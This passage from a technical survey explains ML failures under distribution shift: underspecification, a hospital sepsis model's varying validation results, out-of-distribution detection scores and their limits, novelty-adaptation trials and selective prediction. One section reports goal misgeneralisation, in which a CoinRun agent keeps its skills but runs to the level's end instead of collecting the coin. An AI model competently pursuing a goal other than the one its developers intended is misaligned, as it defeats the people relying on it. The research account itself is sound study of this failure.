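D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on the test set, and these may behave quite differently elsewhere. This differs from the case where a shortcut is the best rule available in the training data, which would probably make every model trained on those data fail in the same way.

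D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person is infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.1 a day both when $\beta = 0.15$ and $D = 20$ and when $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$. But if nobody intervenes, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. When they fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting program started.

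They then looked for the same effect in image recognition by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Their average accuracy on the ordinary test set was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose about 20-fold, to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the altered images.

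For 113 kinds of object, two copies also gave different answers to an average of 24.5% of the ordinary test images. This rose to 50.9% for ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing the same kinds of object in more varied settings.

The researchers found a similar pattern in a medical model. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting point of the final training stage. The copies differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not easily explain the extra variation ($p = 0.007$).

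Underspecification explains only part of the loss, however. On pixelated images, the 50 copies lost an average of 56 percentage points of accuracy and typically differed from that average by two or three points, so picking the best copy would not have helped much. The differences matter more for testing, because a developer who has checked one copy on a new camera cannot assume that a retrained copy with the same test score will behave the same way.

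### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A system that takes actions can also fail while remaining skilful. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied programs that learn by trial and reward. They distinguish programs that lose their skills in new conditions from those that keep their skills but pursue something other than what their developers rewarded. They call the second failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

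In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Researchers trained a program to play it and rewarded the program only for reaching the coin, so the reward matched the intended goal. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the program still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

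In training, the program earned the same reward for going to the coin as for going right, and it appeared to have learned to go right. Its behaviour was also consistent with having learned to go to the wall at the end. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the program reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

In another experiment, researchers trained a program to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned the colour and not the shape. Nothing in its training showed which of the two its developers intended.

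Langosco and colleagues say that such a program has a goal only in a limited sense. They compare how probable its path would be if the program were seeking some reward with how probable it would be if the program were a mere mechanism. In a small grid world, a program that kept going to the old location of its target counted as goal-seeking with a probability of 0.9999. The probability was 0.07 for a program that had memorised its route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The researchers admit that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The distinction still matters for safety because a system that keeps its skills can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

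In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the program to find coins placed anywhere else. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a program also generalised to the correct goal when it continued to learn in levels with moved coins, without any information about the reward. But all of these remedies depended on someone realising that the coin might move. When a system has a more complicated task, its developers may not know which two things have always occurred together in training.

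### A sepsis model in hospitals

The failures described so far happened in experiments. Epic, an electronic health records supplier, provided hospitals with a model that warns staff about patients at risk of *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model's first version was a regression with fixed coefficients, so it used the same weights at every hospital.

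Several independent groups, including one in 2021, tested the sepsis model on patients from outside its development data, a process called *external validation*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that their results ranged from an AUC of 0.47 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5, so the model ranged from slightly worse than chance to quite good.

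A difference in prevalence alone cannot explain this range. The AUC compares patients with sepsis to patients without it, so it stays the same when only the proportion of the two groups changes. The patients, the hospitals' records or the studies' methods must have differed. The methods probably explain some of the range. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, notes that the definition of a sepsis case strongly influences the reported performance of such models. The range is therefore good evidence that a hospital could not rely on a result from elsewhere, but weaker evidence of how much the model itself deteriorated from one hospital to the next.

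Epic released a second version in November 2022, trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a clear improvement, but the results still varied widely between institutions, and staff had to deal with many alarms, few of which were correct. A model can have a good AUC even when few of its alarms are correct, as the two columns of the prevalence table show. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

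Local data also go out of date. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, used chest X-rays from one institution to train a model to recognise COVID-19. The model had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from the first dataset, collected up to February 2021, but 0.67 on the same institution's second dataset, which ran until January 2022.

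### "Out of distribution" when the training data are undisclosed

In all these cases somebody could compare the new inputs with a known training set, which is much harder with a foundation model. Zhao describes such a model's training data as a mixture of many sources, $P_{\text{pre}} = \sum_j \alpha_j P_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the share of source $j$. A broad mixture makes many inputs less unusual, but outsiders rarely know the sources or their shares, so they cannot tell exactly what it covers. A model may look robust on a benchmark only because the benchmark resembles something in its training data.

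*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines "out of distribution" in terms of the stages of a model's training. These include *pretraining* on a huge body of text or images, *fine-tuning* on examples of instructions and good responses, and further training on people's preferences. Each stage $k$ has its own data distribution $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$. An input is out of distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that distribution, for example if its probability falls below a threshold $\tau_k$. It is out of distribution for the model as a whole if it is out of distribution for any stage that matters for the task.

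One of their examples is a programming request in an unusual format. The pretraining data may include plenty of similar code, while the fine-tuning data include no instructions in that format. If the model fails, it has the relevant knowledge but does not follow the instruction, so giving it more facts would not help. A request may also be unusual in several ways at once, as when a doctor asks about a new drug in a patient group that the training data hardly cover.

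The definition is clearer than the usual talk of "the" training distribution, but applying it requires access to the data. When a company keeps its pretraining data secret, nobody outside can calculate the probability or check the threshold, so only the developer can determine whether a case was unfamiliar to the model. Others have to infer this from the model's behaviour, which is weak evidence because a model can also fail on familiar material.

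### Whether to adjust the model

Most researchers studying distribution shift look for ways to change the model, either by training it differently in advance or by updating it in use. In a May 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues call the assumption behind this approach *model-centrism* and argue that it is sometimes mistaken. A system should search to answer a question about yesterday's news, use a calculator to multiply two twenty-digit numbers, and refer some questions to a person.

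To make the argument precise, they define the set of inputs that a model could handle with an expected loss of at most $\varepsilon$ under some setting $\theta'$ of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\Theta) = \{x : \exists\,\theta'\in\Theta \text{ such that } \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\theta'}(x),y)] \le \varepsilon\}$$

They take $\Theta$ to be every parameter setting that a practical adjustment could reach. Inputs that no setting in $\Theta$ covers are beyond what they call the *parameter coverage ceiling*. They argue that facts that appeared after training lie beyond this ceiling, because an update can add only the information in its data, and unlabelled questions from users do not contain the answers. They make the same claim about tasks that need exact computation. Search engines, tools and human experts can supply what the parameters lack.

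They propose a system that diagnoses how an input departs from the training data, chooses between several responses, can use resources outside the model, and checks the result before accepting it. They call such systems *agentic*, a word more commonly used for any AI system that acts through tools. They do not claim that any existing system meets all these conditions. Their evidence is that partial versions, such as models that look up documents before answering, have already proved useful.

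Much of the argument depends on the word "practical". Retraining a model on yesterday's newspapers both adjusts the model and supplies the missing facts. There will always be later news, so the point about recent events still stands, but it concerns the speed and cost of retraining more than a fixed limit on what parameters can hold. The case for exact computation is weaker. It relies partly on experiments published in 2023, which may not describe current models, and Wang and colleagues present it as a sketch, not a full proof. Their formal result is that a model with outside resources can handle at least as many inputs as the model alone, which they call tautological.

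They discuss seven objections to their proposal. One is that larger models will solve the problem. They agree that scaling helps, but reply that it cannot give a model facts from after its training. Another is that the proposal merely renames existing techniques. They answer that those techniques don't determine when each should be used. They partly concede that outside resources bring new ways to fail, since a search can return the wrong document and errors can build up over several steps, but they think these failures are at least easier to inspect than a confident wrong answer from a model alone. They also withdraw an earlier claim that their approach includes everything the older methods can do, because a system already in use cannot make up for all the choices made in its original training.

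Outside resources also contain only what somebody already knows. In the first days of a new disease, there is no article about it to retrieve, and the system can do little more than pass the case to a doctor. Under the proposal, the system must diagnose the unfamiliar input before it turns to a search engine, a calculator or a doctor. But a network that has learned a shortcut may give a confident answer with no sign of trouble, and then the system won't consult any of them.

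## Detecting an unfamiliar input

A classifier gives an answer for every input, so detecting an unfamiliar one requires another measurement. Engineers usually compute an *anomaly score* $A(x)$, which should increase as the input $x$ becomes less like the training data, and choose a threshold $\tau$. If $A(x) \ge \tau$, the system raises an alarm. Otherwise, it uses the model's answer. Developers decide separately what the system does after an alarm, such as stopping or asking a person. They can compute all the common scores without examples of the unfamiliar inputs they want to detect.

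### Distance from the training data

The simplest score is the distance from the new input to its nearest neighbour in the training set $D$:

$$A(x) = \min_{x' \in D} d(x, x')$$

A single stray training example can distort a score based only on the distance to the nearest neighbour. If a leaf was accidentally included among the stonefly photographs, similar leaves would look ordinary. Averaging the distance over the $k$ nearest neighbours makes the score more stable. The *local outlier factor* then divides this average by the neighbours' own average distance to their nearest neighbours. This accounts for how spread out the data is nearby, just as a house two kilometres from the next one is isolated for a town but normal for the Scottish Highlands.

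An *isolation forest* needs no distances. A program picks a feature at random, splits the training data at a random value of it, and repeats this until every example is alone. It builds many such trees. A few splits are usually enough to separate a point that lies far from the others. If $\bar{h}(x)$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate $x$, and $c(n)$ is the number expected in a random tree of $n$ examples, the score is

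$$A(x) = 2^{-\bar{h}(x)/c(n)}$$

This is 0.5 for a typical point and approaches 1 for one that is very easy to isolate.

Such methods work well if somebody has already measured a few meaningful features. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) illustrates this with a famous set of iris measurements. If the training data contain only two of the three species, flowers of the third, setosa, are obvious outliers because their petals are much shorter.

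Photographs are harder, since two pictures of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. Researchers therefore measure distances between *features*, the list of numbers $z = E(x)$ that a deep network computes in its next-to-last layer. The *Mahalanobis* method finds the average list $\mu_k$ for each known class and scores an input by its distance from the nearest average:

$$A(x) = \min_k\, (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

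The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, so a deviation counts for less in a feature that varies a lot.

### Reconstruction error

Another approach is to give the network a second task that it should fail on unfamiliar inputs. Dietterich's example is NavLab, a self-driving van from the early 1990s. Its network predicted the steering angle from a camera image and also produced a reconstruction of the image. If the reconstruction was poor, the steering angle was suspect.

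The modern version is an *autoencoder*, which consists of an encoder $E$ that compresses an image and a decoder $G$ that rebuilds it as $\hat{x} = G(E(x))$. For an image of $h \times w$ pixels, the score is the average squared difference between the original and the copy:

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{u,v} \lVert x[u,v] - \hat{x}[u,v] \rVert^2$$

The difficulty is limiting the network's capacity. A network with too much capacity learns to compress images in general, so it reproduces a leaf as accurately as a stonefly. Dietterich said in 2024 that "very few people can get this to work".

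### Softmax probability and logits

An ordinary classifier already computes numbers that can serve as scores. Its last layer gives each class $k$ a *logit*, which is a weighted sum of the features. The *softmax* function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\ell_k = \sum_j w_{jk} z_j, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_m e^{\ell_m}}$$

The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest $p_k$, which is used as the classifier's confidence in its answer. The *maximum logit* is the largest $\ell_k$. A low value of either suggests an unfamiliar input, so the anomaly scores are $-\max_k p_k$ and $-\max_k \ell_k$.

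The maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit can disagree, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image the logits 12, 4 and 4, and another image 5, −3 and −3. The top probability is 99.9% in both cases, but the maximum logit drops from 12 to 5. If the second image shows something unfamiliar, such as a leaf, only the maximum logit gives any sign of that.

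### How well the scores work

Researchers usually compare anomaly scores by the *AUROC*, another name for the AUC reported for the sepsis model. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen novel case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen known one, so random guessing gives 0.5, as before. The AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli, Fern and Dietterich (2022) compared scores on CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs, 32 pixels square, of 100 kinds of object. They trained a standard network on 80 kinds, treated the other 20 as novel, and averaged the results over five different ways of dividing the kinds.

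| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.717 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.675 |
| Isolation forest on the features | 0.510 |
| Local outlier factor on the features | 0.441 |

The isolation forest did about as well as guessing. The local outlier factor did worse than guessing, because it tended to score the novel images as more ordinary than the known ones.

To find out whether the features or the scores limited detection, the researchers trained another classifier on the features of both known and novel images, although no real system would have the novel images to train on. It reached about 0.80, so the features contained information about novelty that the maximum logit did not use. Retraining the network itself on all 100 kinds only raised the figure to 0.82, which suggests that the network or the tiny pictures were also a limit. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, a similar collection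 with ten kinds of object, six of which they used as known. There, the maximum logit scored 0.78, the classifier trained on known and novel images 0.91, and the version with the retrained network 0.99.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers that are more accurate on their known classes also tend to be better at detecting novel ones, although their more specialised features might be expected to make them worse. On the standard small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for novel ones was 0.95. Across many kinds of network tested on ImageNet, with 1,000 known and 1,000 novel categories, it was 0.88 when the novel categories resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Training the classifier for longer and with more varied distortions of the pictures was enough to make the maximum logit the best method on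 four of six benchmarks. A vision transformer departed from the trend, but its earlier training had included some of the supposedly unseen categories.

Vaze and colleagues attribute the link to *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A more accurate model tends to be better calibrated, so its low confidence is a better sign that something is wrong. But a detector can outperform others and still not be good. Dietterich put the maximum logit's AUROC between 0.73 and 0.91 across the experiments he reviewed.

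### The familiarity hypothesis

Surprisingly, a single number from an ordinary classifier outperforms methods designed to find outliers. Dietterich and Guyer looked for the reason in the features the network learns. Training moves images of each known class away from the centre of the feature space into their own cluster, while most novel images stay near the centre and so are not outliers. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, an image of a known class activated on average about ten features above a level of 1, while a novel image activated only about six.

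The *familiarity hypothesis* is that the maximum logit helps detect unfamiliar inputs mainly because familiar features are missing, not because the network detects new ones. Suppose a network has never been trained on elephants. It has no features for trunks and tusks, so it cannot use them to tell that the animal is new. But an elephant's head activates few of the features the network uses for dogs or horses, so the logits are low.

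To test this, the researchers had to show that the missing activity came from the object and not from the background. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, such as cats and buses, to serve as novel objects. In pictures of known objects, they blurred the object and left the rest sharp, so any feature whose activity changed must have depended on the object. They called a feature a *presence feature* if blurring reduced its activity. In 857 pictures of novel objects, they then calculated how much each type of feature had lowered the logit. Presence features that normally support the chosen class accounted for virtually all the variation in the novelty score, so a novel object affected the network in much the same way as a blurred one.

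Three predictions of the hypothesis also held up. Hiding part of a known object should make it look novel, and when the researchers blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. The maximum logit should do better than the Mahalanobis method, which also counts features irrelevant to the class in question. On five data sets, the maximum logit scored 0.73 to 0.88 and the Mahalanobis method 0.45 to 0.63. Training on additional classes should supply more informative features. Adding 80 classes to the training of a network that had to recognise ten raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the score used only the logits of the original ten.

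This method can miss novelty when an input also contains familiar features. An elephant with wings has all the features an elephant classifier detects, and the wings do not lower its score, so the system accepts it as an elephant. The system also accepts a picture of a familiar car and an unfamiliar vehicle, because the car alone produces a high logit. Dietterich and Guyer suggest scoring each object separately, which helps if the system can find the unfamiliar object. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) describes a related "familiarity trap", in which classifiers misclassify novel categories with high confidence as known ones that closely resemble them.

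Dietterich concludes that detecting the wings would require distances, or a model of which features normally occur together. But distances worked worst on learned features. Dietterich and Guyer think this limitation may be inherent in learning features from data that lacks the novel classes. They compare it to a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal lines were later almost blind to lines in the other direction.

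### When most alarms are false

Even a much better detector could raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is novel, and a detector flags 95% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are novel, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar inputs, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. A test for a rare disease has the same problem when offered to the general public.

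Real detectors are often worse than this one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image models with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The scores based on logits and probabilities missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. With a detection rate below 40%, fewer than 1% of the alarms in the example would be correct.

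Whether these false alarms matter depends on what has to be done about each one. An entomologist who looked through the 5,090 flagged images instead of all 100,000 would save much work and still find 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, but a car that braked at every alarm would be undrivable. Liu and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should look for novel objects only where they could affect its driving, such as on the road ahead but not in the shops along the street. This removes many false alarms with little loss of safety.

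A change that affects many inputs is much easier to notice. Among 1,000 familiar inputs, the same detector would raise about 50 false alarms, usually between 36 and 64 if the inputs are independent. If a tenth of the inputs became novel, the total number of alarms would rise to about 140. An operator could then be confident that something had changed, even without knowing which alarms were correct. Prijatelj and colleagues give a general theory of this kind of inference, in which a system detects novelty when its observations rule out every hypothesis it has about their source. However, evidence that builds up over many observations is little help to a car that encounters a Onewheel for the first time.

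### What no detector can guarantee

Bayes' rule shows what an ideal detector would need to know. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are novel, $p(x)$ the probability density of familiar inputs and $q(x)$ that of novel ones. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{novel}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The training data provide information only about $p$. Ignoring $q$ and flagging whatever is improbable under $p$ can fail, as a simple example from Li and colleagues shows. Familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and novel ones come from a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A terrible model that places the familiar numbers far to the left of all the data ranks larger numbers as stranger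 and gets 0.92, the best possible score. If the novel numbers were centred on −2 instead, the terrible model would score only 0.08. The training data don't show which of these cases applies.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no detection method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which novel inputs matter. Whatever score the developers use to flag novelty, the novel inputs could be of a kind that gets the same scores as familiar ones.

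In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) used *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning theory to study this question. In this theory, a problem is learnable if some procedure, given enough training data, will very probably come close to the best achievable error, whichever of the permitted distributions the data come from. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for detection to be learnable in several practical scenarios. Where such a condition fails, no procedure can meet this standard, however many familiar examples it receives.

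Detection can still work in practice despite these results, because nobody needs a detector for every conceivable input. Stream ecologists, for example, know roughly what else ends up in a net, and a developer can choose and test a score with that in mind. But someone who knows the setting has to supply the assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs are likely. A detector is therefore most reliable for the kinds of unfamiliar input that people have at least roughly foreseen.

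### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that feature distances measure whether an input has unusual features, and confidence scores measure whether the model is unsure which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a dog if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats.

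Both types of score failed in some of their experiments. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because the network had not been trained to tell them apart, and the Mahalanobis method's AUROC was only 0.54. Confidence scores work poorly on familiar images that contain several objects, for which more than one label is correct. When the researchers compared only such images with novel ones, the AUROC was about 0.6.

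They also consider the usual remedies:

- Developers can train the model to be unsure about a set of extra images. This improved detection on most benchmarks, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of known objects, which the model should still recognise.
- They can add a class for "anything else". With cups and skyscrapers as the examples of this class, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
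- They can measure how much several plausible models disagree. With more training data the models converge, so the disagreement shrinks, although there are as many novel objects in the world as before.

The scores may still be useful as an imperfect substitute, just as a thermometer helps doctors look for infection without measuring it directly. In Dietterich and Guyer's experiments, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.88 on CIFAR-10, far above chance. Li and colleagues accept that training on large and varied data generally improves detection, but they argue that scale does not remove the mismatch. Even when they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and novel examples, using features from DINOv2, a large model trained on images from across the internet, its AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult benchmark. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because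 a more flexible classifier might have separated the features better.

They recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but the theorem of Zhang and colleagues limits this approach because the estimate requires some idea of $q$. The "anything else" experiment shows what happens when that idea is wrong. The criticism convincingly explains why the scores fail, but it does not provide a general replacement.

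### Language and vision-language models

The same problem appears with text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96% of the time on familiar material. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the confidence scores also accepted more than 95% of the pairs from one unfamiliar collection, SNLI, and more than 92% from another, QNLI, which is about what guessing would achieve. The SNLI result may be less worrying because SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model could often be right about its pairs, and rejecting those would serve no purpose. QNLI pairs questions with sentences that may or may not contain the answer, so the model's labels do not fit the task.

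A user can also ask a vision-language model whether anything in a picture is out of place. *CAVE* (2025), a benchmark for this ability, defines an anomaly as a situation that disrupts an established pattern or expectation, not merely a statistical rarity. This definition covers a winged elephant, even though all its parts are familiar. The benchmark also grades each anomaly by how hard it is to spot, how surprising it is and how urgently it requires action. The urgency grade is useful for safety because a purple lamp post and a pram in the fast lane are both unexpected, but a driver needs to react only to the pram.

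Asking the model whether a scene is anomalous does not avoid the base-rate problem. If it wrongly reported an anomaly in 5% of ordinary street scenes, and only one scene in 1,000 contained a real anomaly, at least 98% of its warnings would be false, however well it explained them.

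## Adapting, abstaining and stopping safely

An alarm about an unfamiliar input is only useful if the system can do something better than act on the model's answer. It can adapt and carry on, decline to answer, or switch to a *fallback*, which is what a system does when it cannot carry out its task safely. Adaptation is the most ambitious of these, and much of the research on it uses games, where failure does no harm.

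### The SAIL-ON trials

The SAIL-ON programme aimed to produce agents that could recover from a sudden change on their own. Holder and colleagues report that ten teams built the agents and six built the tests. The tests included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft and CartPole, as well as image and activity recognition. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three of these domains and in a separate military simulation.

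A trial is a series of tasks, such as 100 games of Monopoly. The first games are ordinary, then the evaluators change the game without telling the agent and keep the change until the end. A second program, the *baseline*, goes through the same series. It plays the ordinary game well but has no way of dealing with novelty. The evaluators repeat the trial many times, making the change at different points.

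The two groups of teams must be kept separate for the trials to test the unforeseen. If a team planned to alter gravity in Angry Birds and also built an agent, for example, it would give that agent a variable for gravity and a way to re-estimate it. Anything the team had not thought of would be missing from both the agent and the test.

Secrecy also makes results hard for outside reviewers to verify, because they cannot see the novelties. The evaluators had thought of every change in advance, so the trials tested changes that one particular group of people had not foreseen, rather than changes that nobody could have foreseen.

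### Two measures of recovery

Let $P_\alpha$ be the agent's performance and $P_\beta$ the baseline's. *Novelty reaction performance* compares the agent after the change with the baseline before it, and *performance task improvement* compares the two after the change:

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}}, \qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

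If the baseline wins 80% of games before the change and 30% after, and the agent wins 60% after, the NRP is $60/80 = 0.75$ and the PTI is $60/90 \approx 0.67$. An NRP of 1 means the agent plays the changed game as well as the baseline played the original. A PTI of 0.5 means the agent does no better in the changed game than the baseline, which cannot adapt.

Neither measure is enough alone. If a change makes the game nearly unwinnable, and the agent wins 2% of games and the baseline 1%, the PTI is 0.67 but the NRP is only 0.025. If a change is almost harmless, and the agent wins 80% and the baseline 78%, the NRP is 1 but the PTI is barely above 0.5. Both formulas also leave out the agent's earlier record, so an agent that fell from 95% to 60% gets the same scores as one that won 60% all along. The evaluators also calculated both measures for just the first tenth of the changed games, which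 shows how fast an agent recovered.

### Recovery without detection

In the programme, recovery did not directly depend on accurate detection. Some agents kept playing well because their methods did not rely on the details that had changed. The teams also developed ways for agents to describe what was new, but this did not significantly help the agents adapt. Kejriwal and colleagues studied resilience without adaptation by testing 30 fixed strategies for a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. They tested the strategies under 20 altered payoff tables and found that robustness varied widely from one strategy to another.

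An AI system can recover from a change without detecting it. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a Monopoly program that looks only one move ahead and values the resulting position with a formula. The formula's variables include rents, the order of the properties and the odds of each dice roll. The program reads most of these from the current state of the game and re-estimates the dice odds from the rolls it observes. If the rent on a hotel doubles, the formula therefore produces new values without any retraining.

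An independent evaluator tested the agent against three baseline players and kept the novelties secret. It won 76% of games before any change. The results for the changes that the evaluator classed as hard were:

| What changed | Trials with correct detection | Games won | Games won by the best rival team |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object or action | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Attributes such as rents and mortgage rates | 75% | 62% | 46% |
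| Positions of properties and colour sets | 32% | 82% | 68% |

The agent detected the altered positions least often but won most of those games. With new kinds of object or action, it won little more than 25% of games, the share each of four equal players would win. The changes may not be equally difficult, so these results do not show that detection is useless. The agent probably did worse with new kinds of object or action because the formula had variables for positions and prices but none for a new kind of thing.

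People did much better than programs at Gamage and colleagues' altered version of Angry Birds. The 47 participants, none of them experienced players, correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, usually in the first altered task, while the best program averaged about 45%. When gravity pointed upwards, people solved 92% of the later tasks, and none of the 11 programs solved more than 3%. Several of the programs aimed with a supplied trajectory planner that still calculated paths for ordinary gravity, so they could not correct their aim however long they practised. These were small programs built for one game, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger and newer models.

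Noticing a change mattered for people in some tasks but not in others. When a rising air current became slightly stronger, players only had to adjust their aim a little, and they did equally well whether or not they noticed. In some other tasks, players who took longer to notice the change adapted less well.

In *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022) tried to predict how hard 12 changes to Angry Birds would be for agents to handle, by comparing the successful shots that random players found with and without each change. Adaptive agents later passed 39% of levels with changes rated easy or medium and 22% of levels with changes rated hard. But one change rated easy lowered the agents' pass rate by 13 percentage points, while one rated medium lowered it by only 2. Holder and colleagues conclude that there is still no clear way to measure difficulty in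 advance.

### Learning a replacement for a failed step

Adjusting a variable does not help if the agent's plan stops working altogether. For such cases, *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) combines a planner with a program that learns by trial and reward. The agent has to make a pogo stick in a small grid world modelled on Minecraft. The planner lists the steps and the expected effect of each. If a step does not have that effect, the agent starts learning and is rewarded for reaching any state from which the rest of the plan can continue. The agent favours new actions and the failed step, on the assumption that the novelty caused the problem.

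In one test, the agent could no longer break trees without an axe. It needed about 2,350 steps to learn this, compared with 98,000 and 557,000 for two programs that reused earlier training in other ways. In the hardest test, the agent had to stand one block away from a new kind of tree and place a tap next to the tree. It learned to do this in about 28,500 steps and then succeeded 95% of the time, while the other two programs never settled on a solution.

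The researchers chose these changes, so there was no wall, and the environment gave the agent a list of the new objects and actions. The agent could also restart the task after each failure. A car that hits spilled oil cannot start over, and even a robot that could safely do so might wear out before making 28,500 attempts.

An agent that cannot adapt to a novelty in time may still be able to detect it and stop. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) reports that an agent in the programme's military simulation received full marks for destroying the target without casualties on its own side. It received half marks if it did not destroy the target but had no casualties within the time limit, for example because it detected the novelty and aborted the mission.

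### Declining to answer

A system that only gives answers can stop by withholding one. In *selective prediction*, developers add to the model $f$ a function $g$ that equals 1 when the system should use the model's answer and 0 when it should decline. The *selective risk* is the average loss on the inputs it answers:

$$R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,L(f(x),y)\,g(x)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,g(x)\,]}$$

When a model can decline to answer, its error rate is calculated over only the inputs it answers. Suppose a model is given 1,000 X-rays, 800 sharp and 200 blurred, and would misread 2% of the sharp ones and 30% of the blurred ones. If it answers them all, it makes 76 errors in 1,000. If it declines the blurred ones, it makes 16 errors in 800, but a radiologist has to read the other 200.

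Developers can choose a threshold that keeps the selective risk below a limit with high probability, but they have to choose it using data from the old setting. If 50 of the sharp X-rays later show a disease that isn't on the model's list, and the model confidently gives each one a label from that list, the selective risk rises from 2% to about 8% while the number of refusals stays the same.

### Conformal prediction

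*Conformal prediction* gives a range of answers with a stated chance of containing the right one. In its simplest form, developers keep back $n$ labelled cases, the *calibration set*, and record how far the model's prediction is from the truth in each. For an error rate of $\alpha$, they sort these errors and take the one in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$. This is the margin $q$ that they add on both sides of every new prediction $\hat{y}(x)$:

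$$\hat{C}(x) = [\,\hat{y}(x) - q,\ \hat{y}(x) + q\,], \qquad P\bigl(y \in \hat{C}(x)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

For a model that predicts the strength of concrete, with 99 calibration samples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 6 megapascals and the model predicts 40, the interval runs from 34 to 46.

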